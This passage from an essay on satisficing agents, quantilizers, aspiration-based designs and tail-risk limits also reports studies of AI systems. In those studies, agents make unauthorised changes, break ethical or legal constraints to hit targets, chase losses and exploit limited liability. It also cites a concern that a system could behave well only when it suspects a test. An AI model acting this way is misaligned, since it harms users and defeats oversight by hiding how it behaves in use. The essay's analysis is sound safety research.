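Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who studied CVaR limits) made a similar argument in 2011, in a post called "Satisficers want to become maximisers". In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), he argues more broadly that many pathological behaviours are compatible with satisficing. People tend to picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort it can, leaves the rest of the world alone, and would sooner give up than do serious damage. A threshold guarantees none of this, so designers who want these properties have to define them. Armstrong suggests, among other things, that a proper satisficer would

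- not give effective help to an agent that maximises the same goal,
- not put up effective resistance to an agent that minimises it, and
- not have large effects on the world for small gains.

An ordinary satisficer can easily violate the second condition. If someone starts disabling the painting robots and the chance of success drops below 0.95, the agent has to find a plan that brings it back to at least 0.95, and that plan may be extreme.

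A satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on the order in which it considers plans. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes an agent that must keep a room at a certain brightness. If it considers plans in order of their effort and side effects, it will adjust the curtains long before it considers launching a satellite to block the sun. The safety here comes from the ordering, which, if applied strictly, makes the agent minimise effort and side effects subject to a threshold.

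A rule of this kind already appears in AI engineering. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) considers how to choose the language model that uses the fewest resources while still completing a task with a required probability. If that probability is 0.9, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time qualifies only for tasks of up to two steps, because 0.95³ is about 0.86. A model that is right 99% of the time qualifies for up to ten steps. For longer tasks, the paper recommends redesigning the task, for example by adding a human check before each irreversible step.

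A satisficer may also never settle down if its target is out of reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a learning rule that scores each option as

(its share of past trials) × (its average reward − the target),

and always picks the option with the highest score. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.4. With a target of 0.5, the agent eventually settles on the better option. With a target of 0.7, both scores are negative, and an option looks less bad the less often the agent has tried it. The agent therefore keeps going back to the worse option, in about a quarter of its trials, because 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced this kind of loss.

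### Effort in the successes and neglect in the failures

Discussions of satisficers can conflate two worries. One is that the agent will make extreme efforts in the 95% of cases where it succeeds. The other is that it will neglect or gamble with the remaining 5%.

The pink-car argument supports the worry about extreme effort, since an agent that turns a galaxy into pink cars does its damage while succeeding and makes failure extremely rare. The objection that a 0.95 threshold doesn't exclude a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success is also about effort. Neither argument covers what happens when the car stays unpainted. The earlier results on bold play show that an agent maximising its chance of success will give up whatever it could have kept after a failure if this improves its odds.

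Armstrong's argument from undefined behaviour supports both worries, but it shows only what the threshold permits. A satisficer may accept a plan that burns down the garage whenever it fails to paint the car, but it has no reason to prefer such a plan unless it has another aim, such as saving effort.

The most natural remedy is to have the agent make the least effort that meets its threshold. Such an agent won't build a galaxy of robots, but it will skip any precaution that only limits the damage after a failure, because the precaution takes effort and doesn't help it reach 95%. The saver in the example of three plans likewise chose the catastrophic plan C to save one more unit. The commenter's ordering avoids this if it counts side effects as well as effort, including those that occur only when the plan fails. But then someone has to measure the side effects, which is much of the work that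 the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to make an agent settle for less than the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer, which works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
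2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where their total probability under γ is q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 0.05 and 1,000 equally likely actions, the quantilizer picks one of the best 50. Each of those now has a probability of 2% instead of 0.1%, and the others have none. In general, if P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

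P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.05, the quantilizer does at most 20 times as much harm, on average, as someone acting from the trusted distribution. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. The quantilizer reaches it when all the harmful actions are among the best 5% by the agent's utility. If harm is unrelated to utility, the quantilizer does no more harm on average than the person it imitates.

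The bound also limits how often a quantilizer delegates a task by building a maximiser, whereas an ordinary satisficer has no such limit. If a person would respond to the task this way one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most one time in 50,000.

Because c(a) measures how much harm an action does, whether it succeeds or fails, the bound addresses both worries. But a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may fail much more or less than 5% of the time, depending on how good the trusted actions are. If at least 5% of them succeed with probability 0.95 or more, it meets a 95% threshold. If only one in 10,000 does, q may have to be as small as 0.0001 to meet that threshold, which raises the bound on expected harm to 10,000 times the average harm of the trusted actions.

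| Share of trusted actions that are disastrous | Highest chance of disaster, q = 0.05 | Highest chance of disaster, q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | No limit |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | No limit |
| 1 in 20 | No limit | No limit |

The bound is therefore weakest for goals that people rarely achieve, often the goals for which a powerful agent would be most useful. It is also weak if the trusted distribution isn't very safe. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that the distribution might be safe enough because a teacher may forget to include some failures in an agent's reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the expected harm from ordinary actions is already large, a bound of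 twenty times that harm can be more than anyone would accept.

Repeated decisions are another problem. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.05, a particular pair of actions can become 400 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and a particular sequence of three 8,000 times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, as when a series of ordinary trades corners a market. If the harms of separate decisions just add up, the total is still at most 20 times what it would be under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizing to agents that act over many steps by assuming that harms add up in this way. Under that assumption, a computer can find the policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, one participant in a discussion on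 the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Aspiration-based designs

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators go further and drop the utility function. Instead, the user specifies an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable average results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't try to buy the cheapest fruit or as much of it as possible.

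At each step, the agent works out which average totals it can still reach and chooses an action. If that action would take the average outside the aspiration, the agent chooses randomly between it and another action that brings the average back within it. Suppose the agent wants an average total of 5. Its preferred action can lead to averages from 6 to 8, and another action to averages from 0 to 4. The agent can toss a fair coin to choose between them, then aim for 6 after the preferred action or 4 after the other. It adjusts its aim once it sees the next state, so that the overall average remains 5.

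Usually, many policies satisfy the same aspiration, and the designers want to use this freedom to make the agent safer. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low, resemble a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder in its environment. They advise against maximising any of these measures, because that could also lead to extreme behaviour. The agent would instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

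An aspiration can include a success threshold. In the pink-car example, the user could require a probability of at least 0.95 that the car ends up pink and at most 0.001 that the agent damages another car. A limit like the second one restricts how often a listed accident happens, but not how bad it is, and it doesn't cover accidents nobody thought to list.

The guarantee also applies only to averages, calculated at the start. Like the delivery robot, the agent may aim for much worse results in some branches than in others. In an extreme example from Heitzig's group, a crude version of the agent is told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature. It could meet that target on average by randomising between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Asking for low variance is one way to discourage this.

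An aspiration can also have an upper limit, for example by requiring a success probability between 0.95 and 0.96. The agent could still use the plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999, by following it 95.5% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. If every sensible plan succeeds with probability 0.99, the upper limit even forces the agent to fail on purpose about 3% of the time, without restricting how it fails.

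Dima and colleagues say that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure in itself, since a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But when a reader of the project's online posts objected that satisficers and quantilizers can still seek power, one of the developers replied that they don't recommend relying on plain randomness, partly because unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare. If 1% of the acceptable plans for each task are catastrophic, an agent that picks at random has a 63% chance of choosing at least one catastrophic plan over 100 tasks. The group therefore wants explicit safety criteria to guide the choice, and presents aspirations as only one ingredient of a safe design. That seems right, because an aspiration leaves the agent free to choose a safe plan but doesn't determine which plans are safe.

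### Experiments with AI systems

These designs are mostly theoretical, but researchers have begun to measure how existing AI agents behave when they have a goal. Some of the results bear on the difference between extreme effort and neglect.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 tool-using language models on 201 office tasks each. The models reached the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs. They caused collateral damage, defined as unauthorised changes, in 15.2% of runs, and did both in 11.4%. So damage occurred in about 13% of successful runs and 35% of failed ones. Three-quarters of the damaging runs were still successes, because failures were much less common.

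A success threshold wouldn't account for either kind of damage. But the damage rate among successful runs partly reflects ambiguous instructions, and it was only 4.1% on the 156 tasks with clear instructions. A confusing task could also lead to both failure and damage, so the higher rate among failed runs doesn't show that the models stopped avoiding damage once they had failed.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to hit a performance target. In one version of each scenario, the model was directly told to achieve the result, and in the other it only had an incentive to. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models did so at least 25% of the time. Some later judged their own actions unethical. These rates measure rule-breaking, which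 can make success more likely without making results more variable.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the gambling problem. Six language models repeatedly chose between leaving a game and taking one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss. Some prompts told the model to set its own profit goal.

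| | Without the goal prompt | With the goal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Games ending in bankruptcy | 19% | 36% |
| Share choosing the most variable gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 48–50% |

Telling the models to maximise their reward did not raise bankruptcy by itself, so the effect seems to come from having a goal to reach. A preference for high variance in a losing game also fits the theory of bold play. But an agent that aimed only to reach a fixed goal would stop once it did, whereas these models often raised their goal. The effect ranged from 0.3 percentage points more bankruptcy in one model to 33 in another. All six models are old or small by current standards.

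In a separate slot-machine game, Lee and colleagues found that one of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to choose a stake once and keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. They attribute the difference to how much the model chose to stake after a loss. This looks more like chasing losses than following a plan with a known chance of success.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models exploit limited liability. A player starts with $1 and chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the money runs out. Gold is worse on average, but a player with $1 can lose only $1. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88 and starting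 with silver gives $6.50. With ten rounds, silver is the better start because a player who goes broke early misses too many later rounds.

Three reasoning models chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When told to reason as little as possible, they chose silver in the short game too, as did two models without special training in reasoning. An owner who had to cover the player's debts would average $1.25 from the plan that starts with gold and $4 from choosing silver every time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative test and don't claim statistical significance. The results suggest that a more capable agent may be better at finding a gamble whose losses fall on someone else. But the incentive to gamble comes from limited liability, and the models had no success threshold to meet.

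None of these experiments isolates the effect of a probability threshold. The models had tasks to complete, performance targets, profit goals or a limited budget, but no experiment varied the minimum probability of success required. A direct test could offer an agent plans like A, B and C, change only that minimum, and record which plan the agent chose. Running it with and without a reward for saving money would help show whether any preference for C came from the threshold or from the savings.

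## Should the tail be specified separately, and how?

The argument for specifying the tail separately is that a success threshold limits how often an agent fails but not how badly. The people who set the threshold usually care how bad the failures are, so they need to express that concern in some other way.

The earlier proof about worsening a plan's failures supports the first premise, and banks and heating networks are clear cases of the second. The conclusion is fairly weak, though, because the "something" could be a second limit, a penalty for damage, or an agent that already wants to avoid damage. Among plans A, B and C, an agent that counts damage in full picks B without further instructions.

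A fourth plan makes the choice harder. Plan D saves 5 and fails only once in 10,000 attempts, but a failure causes 100,000 in damage.

| Plan | Probability of success | Damage if it fails | Savings | Expected damage | CVaR (5% tail share) | Expected squared damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 0.95 | 1,000 | 4 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
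| D | 0.9999 | 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

Plan D has both the highest savings and the best chance of success. The agent that maximises its probability of success used to pick the fairly harmless plan A, but it now picks D, and so does the saver who bears no damage. The agent that counts damage still prefers B, because D is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to it. A stricter success threshold would make things worse, because D is the only plan that qualifies at 0.999.

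### Explicit costs of failure

Operations researchers argued about a version of this question in the early 1980s. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the agent can take corrective action once it knows what has happened, at a cost the designers set. Standard Oil's chance constraint left out the extraordinary measures that had got the company through past crises, whereas a recourse model would have included their cost.

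The two methods can lead to the same decision. If a heating company pays 1 for each unit of capacity and 20 for each unit of demand it fails to meet, it should add capacity until the chance of needing another unit falls to 1/20. Requiring the company to meet demand with 95% probability gives the same capacity. But Hogan and colleagues adopt Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, and argue that moving from recourse costs to chance constraints loses much of what makes a model useful in practice.

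For example, if the price of capacity doubles, weighing explicit costs would lead the heating company to accept a 10% chance of a shortage, but the threshold keeps the chance at 5% until someone revises the rule. Whoever revises it has to know what a shortage costs, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Hogan and colleagues also examined published applications and found little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care. They called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics had condemned the method in general based on a very simple artificial example, which they had also analyzed incorrectly. Charnes and Cooper had made a similar complaint in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming”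 and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. In their *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and colleagues maintained that the criticism of their example was tangential and didn't affect their conclusions.

An error in one example wouldn't show that thresholds express the cost of failure well. But explicit costs don't always make the size of a failure affect the decision. If the coldest winters became colder, the heating company in the example would face larger shortages but would still buy the same capacity, because one more unit of capacity reduces every shortage by one unit. The size of failures does affect the decision if the cost per unit rises with the shortage, or if the company can choose between kinds of failure, as it can with plans B and C.

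### One utility function for everything

Someone who accepts explicit costs may go further and say that a separate tail clause is redundant. They would argue that if the agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function that correctly scores every possible outcome, catastrophes included, each part of the tail already has its proper weight. A tail clause then either changes nothing or forces the agent into a plan that its designers consider worse. For example, a rule that allows at most a 1% chance of any damage would make the agent that counts damage give up plan B, worth 2.5, for plan A, worth −0.1.

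A utility function can also generate the penalty for breaking a constraint, so nobody has to add one by hand. *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming* (1986) puts a weight on a constraint that depends on chance, then replaces the uncertain part with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values equally. The resulting problem penalizes violating the constraint on average. An agent with this penalty also values warnings sensibly, unlike the chance-constrained agent in Blau's example.

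This is a strong objection, but it applies equally to the 95% threshold. If designers have a utility function that scores every outcome correctly, they don't need a success threshold either. Designers who use a threshold because they lack such a function can't rely on one to deal with the tail.

They may lack it because severe damage is hard to estimate. The agent that counts damage rejects plan D only if it puts the damage above 25,000. With an estimate of 20,000, D would be worth 5 − 2 = 3, and the agent would prefer it to B. Estimates of the damage from a catastrophe can easily be wrong by a factor of five. A rule that allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage of 1,000 or more excludes D whether the damage is 20,000 or 20 million. The designers still need to know the probability, but they only need to know that the damage is at least 1,000.

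Some designers also don't want the agent to trade catastrophes for savings, however large. If D saved 20, the agent that counts damage would value it at 10 and choose it, but a limit on the chance of catastrophe would still exclude it. Defenders of utility functions can fairly reply that such a limit is odd too, because it permits a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe for a trivial gain and forbids a slightly higher chance for an enormous one. That is a good reason to make the agent count damage within the limit as well, but a weaker reason to drop the limit, especially if the agent itself estimates the savings and could overstate them.

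The third difficulty is that the agent may not bear the designers' losses. When the saver chose among A, B and C, bearing about 2% of the damage was enough to make it prefer B. With D available, it has to bear about 21%. Making the agent pay for all the damage it causes works only if it can pay. An agent that can lose at most 100 compares

- plan B: 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.5
- plan C: 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1
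- plan D: 5 − 0.0001 × 100 = 4.99

and picks D. Liability deters it from the frequent, moderate disaster but not from the rare, enormous one. To make it prefer B, the designers would need an agent that could lose more than 25,000. However good their own utility function is, they can't give it to this agent through fines, so they need a limit on what the agent may do.

### Adding more thresholds

The simplest such limit is a second, stricter threshold. Allowing at most a 0.1% chance of damage of 1,000 or more excludes plan C but not plan D. A third threshold, allowing at most a 0.001% chance of damage of 100,000 or more, also excludes D.

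Each added threshold leaves its own remainder, and the earlier proof applies to everything beyond the last threshold. For example, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of damage of a billion would meet all three. There are also gaps between the thresholds. Plan C would pass if its damage were 999 instead of 1,000, because its failures would then count the same as failures that do damage of 10. An agent that saves money by doing more damage therefore has a reason to stop just short of the next threshold.

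More steps narrow these gaps. Safety engineers often use frequency–consequence curves, which give the highest acceptable frequency of accidents of at least each size. With a step at every size, the requirement becomes

P(D ≥ z) ≤ L(z) for every z,

where D is the damage and L(z) is the permitted probability of damage of at least z. This constrains the whole distribution of losses. If L(z) falls towards zero as z grows, the curve also passes the test that VaR and CVaR fail in the work of Herdegen and colleagues, because the permitted probability of a loss drops below the actual one once the position is large enough. They prove that VaR and CVaR can pass the test too, if suitably adjusted.

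How fast the curve falls matters a great deal. Expected damage is the area under P(D ≥ z), so it can't exceed the area under the curve. Take a total failure allowance of 5% and a curve that starts to fall at damage of 10:

- If L(z) = 0.5/z, damage ten times larger must be ten times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size then adds about 1.15 to the expected damage that the curve permits, so there is no upper limit.
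- If L(z) = 5/z², damage ten times larger must be a hundred times rarer. Expected damage can then never exceed 1.

Even the second curve puts no upper limit on expected *squared* damage. L(z) would have to fall faster than 1/z² to do that. In general, the average of damage to the power γ is finite if the curve falls like 1/z raised to any power greater than γ.

Designers can also read the curve as the damage done by some benchmark plan they would accept. The agent's plan must then be no more likely than the benchmark to do damage of any given size or more. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, everyone who dislikes damage finds the agent's damage no worse than the benchmark's, however steeply their dislike rises with size. Designers who can't agree on how heavily to weigh catastrophes may still agree on a benchmark.

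A weaker version, second-order dominance, compares the average damage above every level c:

E[max(D − c, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − c, 0)] for every c,

where Y is the benchmark's damage. This is the same as a CVaR limit at every tail share, with the benchmark's CVaR as the limit. It lets the agent make moderate losses more frequent if it makes large ones rarer, and everyone whose penalty for damage is linear or convex would accept the exchange.

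Both versions need a sensible benchmark. If plan B were the benchmark, even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage of 11 would break the rule, because B never does damage above 10. Neither version gives the agent a reason to stay below the curve, so the saver, who bears no damage, will take as much of the allowed risk as saves money. If the designers want the curve to still hold after a warning, they have to apply it again then, as recursive constraints do.

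### CVaR or a convex penalty?

A designer can also summarize the tail in one number and set a limit on it. The choice of number determines which disaster counts as worse. Plan C is five times as bad as plan D by CVaR at a tail share of 5%, but D is twenty times as bad as C by expected squared damage. In the next table, the saver who bears no damage picks the cheapest plan that meets the 95% threshold and one further requirement.

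| Further requirement | Plans that qualify | The saver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | D |
| At most a 0.1% chance of damage ≥ 1,000 | A, B, D | D |
| That limit, and at most a 0.001% chance of damage ≥ 100,000 | A, B | B |
| CVaR of at most 200 | A, B, D | D |
| CVaR of at most 10 | A, B | B |
| Expected squared damage of at most 50,000 | A, B, C | C |
| Expected squared damage of at most 5 | A, B | B |
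| No damage above 500 | A, B | B |

Every type of limit excludes both C and D if it is strict enough. A loose limit excludes only one of them, and which one depends on the type.

Either ranking can be reasonable. A company that makes thousands of independent decisions like this, and can pay for the damage, will lose about five times as much from C as from D. But if damage of 100,000 would destroy the company, D is the worse plan, because the company can't offset that loss with savings from its other decisions.

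The designers can change which plan ranks as worse. Lowering the tail share of CVaR from 5% to 0.1% raises D's CVaR to 10,000 and leaves C's at 1,000. The two plans tie at a tail share of 1%. If the penalty is instead damage raised to some power, D ranks as worse than C once the power exceeds about 1.35.

Convex penalties can restrain an agent with little aversion to extreme losses, as Armstrong and Brigo proved, whereas a CVaR limit may not. However, they are very sensitive to guesses about the worst case. A one-in-a-trillion chance of damage of a billion has an expected squared damage of 1,000,000, the same as plan D. Nobody can estimate that probability, so changing the guess can make the plan look terrible or acceptable. If D's damage turns out to be ten times larger than expected, its penalty grows a hundredfold. A threshold at damage of 1,000 wouldn't be affected, which is an advantage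 when the size of the damage is unknown, though a weakness otherwise.

### A hard cap on the shortfall

A cap on loss forbids damage beyond a certain size altogether. Investors can sometimes arrange this through trading. Barski (2018), in *On the shortfall risk control*, points out that quantile hedging can bankrupt the trader, because it leaves nothing in the cases it gives up, and adds the condition

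P(shortfall ≤ L) = 1.

The limit L can be a fixed sum that the trader can cover, or it can vary with the market. In either case, the trader first needs enough capital to guarantee the debt minus L, and uses the rest to raise the probability of covering the debt in full.

For the investor who has 90 and needs 100 in a year, with no interest and κ = 0.4, this has a simple solution. If the shortfall may be at most c, the investor keeps 100 − c safe and makes the usual all-or-nothing bet with what remains. Browne's formula becomes

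maximum P(success) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 10/c) + 0.4),

where 10 is the amount by which the investor's money falls short at the start.

| Largest permitted shortfall | Wealth after a failure | P(success) starting with 90 | Starting money needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.954 | 89.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.893 | 94.7 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.743 | 97.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.655 | 97.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 98.9 |

To keep half the goal safe, the investor can accept a failure rate of about 11% instead of 5%, or start with an extra 5.3 and keep the original threshold. A cap of 10 leaves no money to bet with, so the investor holds cash and never reaches the goal.

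The cap can also move failures away from the most extreme cases. Without one, the bank that sold a call option on a very volatile share gave up on the cases where the share price was extremely high. With a fixed cap on the shortfall, Barski finds that the bank covers its whole debt at low and very high prices and falls short, by no more than the cap, in a band between them. The bank must now cover all but a fixed amount of a large debt, and that amount is no larger at very high prices than at moderate ones. If the share is expected to outperform cash, money for the very high prices is also cheap relative to their probability.

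Barski also allows L to ignore price ranges that the trader considers unrealistic. This brings back the original problem, because the bank can fall short by its entire debt in those ranges. Even with a cap that covers every price range, the trader may be unable to maintain the guarantee if the price can jump in ways the market model leaves out.

Outside trading, guaranteeing a cap is often too expensive or impossible. Herdegen and colleagues note that a company required to be solvent in every possible case would have to charge customers far more, so regulators accept some risk of default. Most designers will therefore have to limit probabilities instead, which requires estimating them.

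### Estimating rare failures

Checking a 95% success rate is easy. If a plan succeeds in all of 59 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that catastrophes are rarer than 1 in 10,000, we need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe, and for 1 in 100,000 we need about 300,000. Estimating the probability precisely takes even more trials. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 billion ordinary runs.

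Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI models, because so many people use them that very rare failures will happen somewhere. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

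To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then give each answer a weight equal to

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

Suppose the alteration makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, raising the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.1. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 0.001. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 will be harmful, and their weights will add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 answers.

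The method fails if the altered model rarely or never produces some of the original's failures. Yang and colleagues warn that a sample may then contain none of those failures, so the weights look stable even though the estimate is too low. Their own method adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely and penalizes concentration on a few easy ways of producing it. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the main type of event, the appearance of particular pieces of text, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were off by a factor of no more than about 16, on average, for events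 rarer than one in ten million.

An error that large may be acceptable if a plan is far below its limit, but the direction of the error matters. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), some methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate. The best-scoring method depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates. For a limit on catastrophes, an overestimate may lead the designers to reject a good plan, but an estimate of zero means plan D meets the limit.

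A probability also has to refer to some set of situations. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with this by defining a distribution of prompts and estimating how often they lead to severe behaviour. Its estimates agree with direct sampling where both are practical, but nobody has validated its estimates of much smaller probabilities.

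The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, wants to estimate such probabilities without finding a single failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if 20 features of a network are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which no practical amount of testing could measure. But if the same situation activates all 20, the probability is 1%. ARC also worries about a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because ordinary tests would then not show how often it fails in use, which is what the designers need to know.

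ARC has since made progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the distribution of a network's inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of its internal activations layer by layer, without running the network on any examples. According to ARC's summary, the method uses about as much computation as N samples and can sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. It works only for untrained networks with random weights. *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks, and one of its larger trained models has just 432 parameters. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if this kind of analysis matched ordinary sampling on most of those larger models.

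### When the agent optimises the estimate

Estimation errors do more harm when an agent uses the estimates to choose its plan. An agent might test each of the four plans 1,000 times and pick the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. Plan A will fail about 10 times, giving an estimate of about 2. Plan D has a 90% chance of not failing at all, in which case its estimate is 0 and the agent picks it. If D fails once, its estimate is 2,000. D's true CVaR is 200, but a test of this size can never produce an estimate close to that.

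Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, found the same problem with simulated investments in five stock indices. Estimates of CVaR from limited data were slightly too low on average, and choosing the portfolio with the lowest estimate made this worse, because it favoured portfolios whose risk the data happened to understate. In one set of 50 simulations, each based on 50 months of data, the estimated CVaR of the chosen portfolios ranged from 10.5% to 49.6% a month, while the true values ranged from 27.4% to 106.1%. With so little data, minimising the variance was more reliable than minimising CVaR, even in markets with occasional large losses.

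More data would help, but tail measures need a lot of it. *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) notes that estimating CVaR at a 1% tail share takes at least 100 times as many samples as estimating an average equally well. It proposes extrapolating from moderately large losses to extreme ones. This can work for stock portfolios, where monthly losses range from small to extreme, but not for Plan D, which has no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

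Testing the chosen plan again on fresh data removes part of the bias. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans that each have a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and tests each one 1,000 times. About 37 of them will have a clean record. If the agent picks one of these, a second test of the same length has a 63% chance of showing at least one catastrophe. But if the agent moves on to the next plan after each failed test, it will soon find one that passes both by luck. Fresh tests also can't reveal a type of failure that the test conditions never produce.

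Designers can rely less on such estimates by building in limits on what the agent can do. A heating company can divide its network with valves, so that one burst pipe can flood a street but not a district. The valves may fail too, but the company can test them separately. If each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Confirming each rate takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the combined system would take about three million. The saving depends on independence, the same assumption as for ARC's 20 features, and a severe enough frost could freeze both valves at once.
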